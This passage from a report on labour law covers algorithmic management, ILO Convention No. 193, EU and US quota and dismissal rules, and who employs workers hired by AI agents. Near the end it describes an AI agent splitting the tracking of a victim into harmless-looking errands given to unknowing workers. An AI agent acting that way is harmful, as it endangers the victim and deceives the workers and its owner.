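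Human review probably costs platforms little compared with the harm it can prevent. In the earlier example of forged documents, a program flagged 2,930 drivers, of whom 1,980 were honest. If a careful review cost $20, reviewing all 2,930 would cost about $59,000. If each honest driver instead lost a week's earnings of $800, they would lose almost $1.6 million in total. The drivers bear that loss, so a platform may not pay for the review unless a rule requires it.

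Platform workers elsewhere may eventually get similar protection. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted its first treaty on platform work, Convention No. 193. Delegates voted 406 to 8 in favour, with 36 abstentions (The Online Citizen, *ILO adopts landmark convention on decent work in the platform economy*, 2026). The convention covers pay, safety, social security and algorithmic management. It applies to self-employed workers as well as employees (Eurofound, *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193*, 2026). But it binds only the countries that ratify it, and they then have to enforce it.

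### The gap for ordinary employees

None of these platform rules cover pickers who are employed directly by a warehouse. The EU's AI Act treats some AI systems for managing staff as high-risk and requires human oversight of them, but Aloisi and De Stefano point out that it does not cover software outside its definition of AI. A program that follows a fixed rule, such as issuing a warning whenever a picker falls below 60 items an hour, might therefore not be covered. Data protection law applies to such a program, but a firm can handle the picker's data lawfully and still set an unreasonable target.

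European employers seem much less likely than American ones to use software to punish workers. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) cites OECD figures showing that 67% of American firms use software to sanction workers, compared with 4% in Europe. European law may explain part of the difference, but so may stronger unions and works councils.

The European Commission plans to fill the gap with a Quality Jobs Act, which would include a chapter on algorithmic management. At the end of November 2026, the commissioner responsible, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal in early December. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a final text. The Platform Work Directive took five years from its proposal to the deadline for putting it into national law, and at that pace the new rules would apply to the picker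 around the end of 2031.

The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to make employers assess risks before they introduce a system, suspend harmful systems, and take responsibility for software they buy. They also want a right to independent human review and a ban on monitoring union activity. The final law may be weaker than they propose.

American protection varies by state. A California law in force since 2022 makes large warehouse employers tell workers their quotas in writing, and bars quotas that stop people from taking required breaks or using the toilet. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses proper notice of their quotas. Amazon denied using fixed quotas and appealed. New York and Minnesota have passed similar laws. Such rules limit how far a firm can speed up the work for the same pay, though they do not raise wages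 directly.

Automated dismissal has proved harder to regulate. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have barred employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss people.

Federal law barely restricts how software sets pay. The national minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and platforms argue it does not apply to contractors. Discrimination law forbids paying someone less because of race or sex, but not because software predicts that they will accept less. Dubal and Negrón want legislators to ban employers from using real-time data to set pay automatically. Their proposal would also cover bonuses and penalties based on live productivity data, so it could rule out some rewards for fast work as well as offers based on a worker's need for money.

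### Who employs a person hired by an AI agent

Most labour laws depend on there being an employer, and an AI agent cannot legally be one. At Andon Labs' shop, the company itself employs the staff whom its agent Luna chose. On RentAHuman, it is less clear who the employer is. A lawyer argues in a JURIST commentary that no contract or labour law was written for such an arrangement. The other party to the worker's contract could be the agent's developer, the company that owns the account, or the website.

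The worker's status is also uncertain. Courts often look at how closely a company controls the work, but they disagree even about ordinary apps. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage, partly because Uber tightly controlled their fares and routes. In January 2026 an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers. According to the commentary, an agent's exact instructions strengthen the case that the worker is an employee, because they leave the worker little to decide.

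That argument is more convincing for someone who takes instructions from the same agent every day than for someone who delivers one soft drink. It also leaves unclear who the employer is. The EU directive presumes employment when a platform controls the work, but on RentAHuman the detailed instructions may come from somebody else's agent. RentAHuman could say it only introduced the two sides, and the agent's owner could say they never saw the instructions.

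Responsibility is even harder to establish if the task is part of a crime. The commentary describes an agent that asks one person when someone leaves a building, another to photograph an address, and a third to note which car is parked outside. Each errand looks harmless, but together they reveal where a victim lives and works. None of the three workers knows the purpose, and the agent's owner may not have foreseen the instructions it gave.

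Lawmakers could settle who must pay the worker by making the account owner liable for whatever the AI agent promises, and the website liable if the owner cannot be found. Without such a rule, a worker who never receives $25 for an errand would have to work out whom to sue, which would cost far more than $25.
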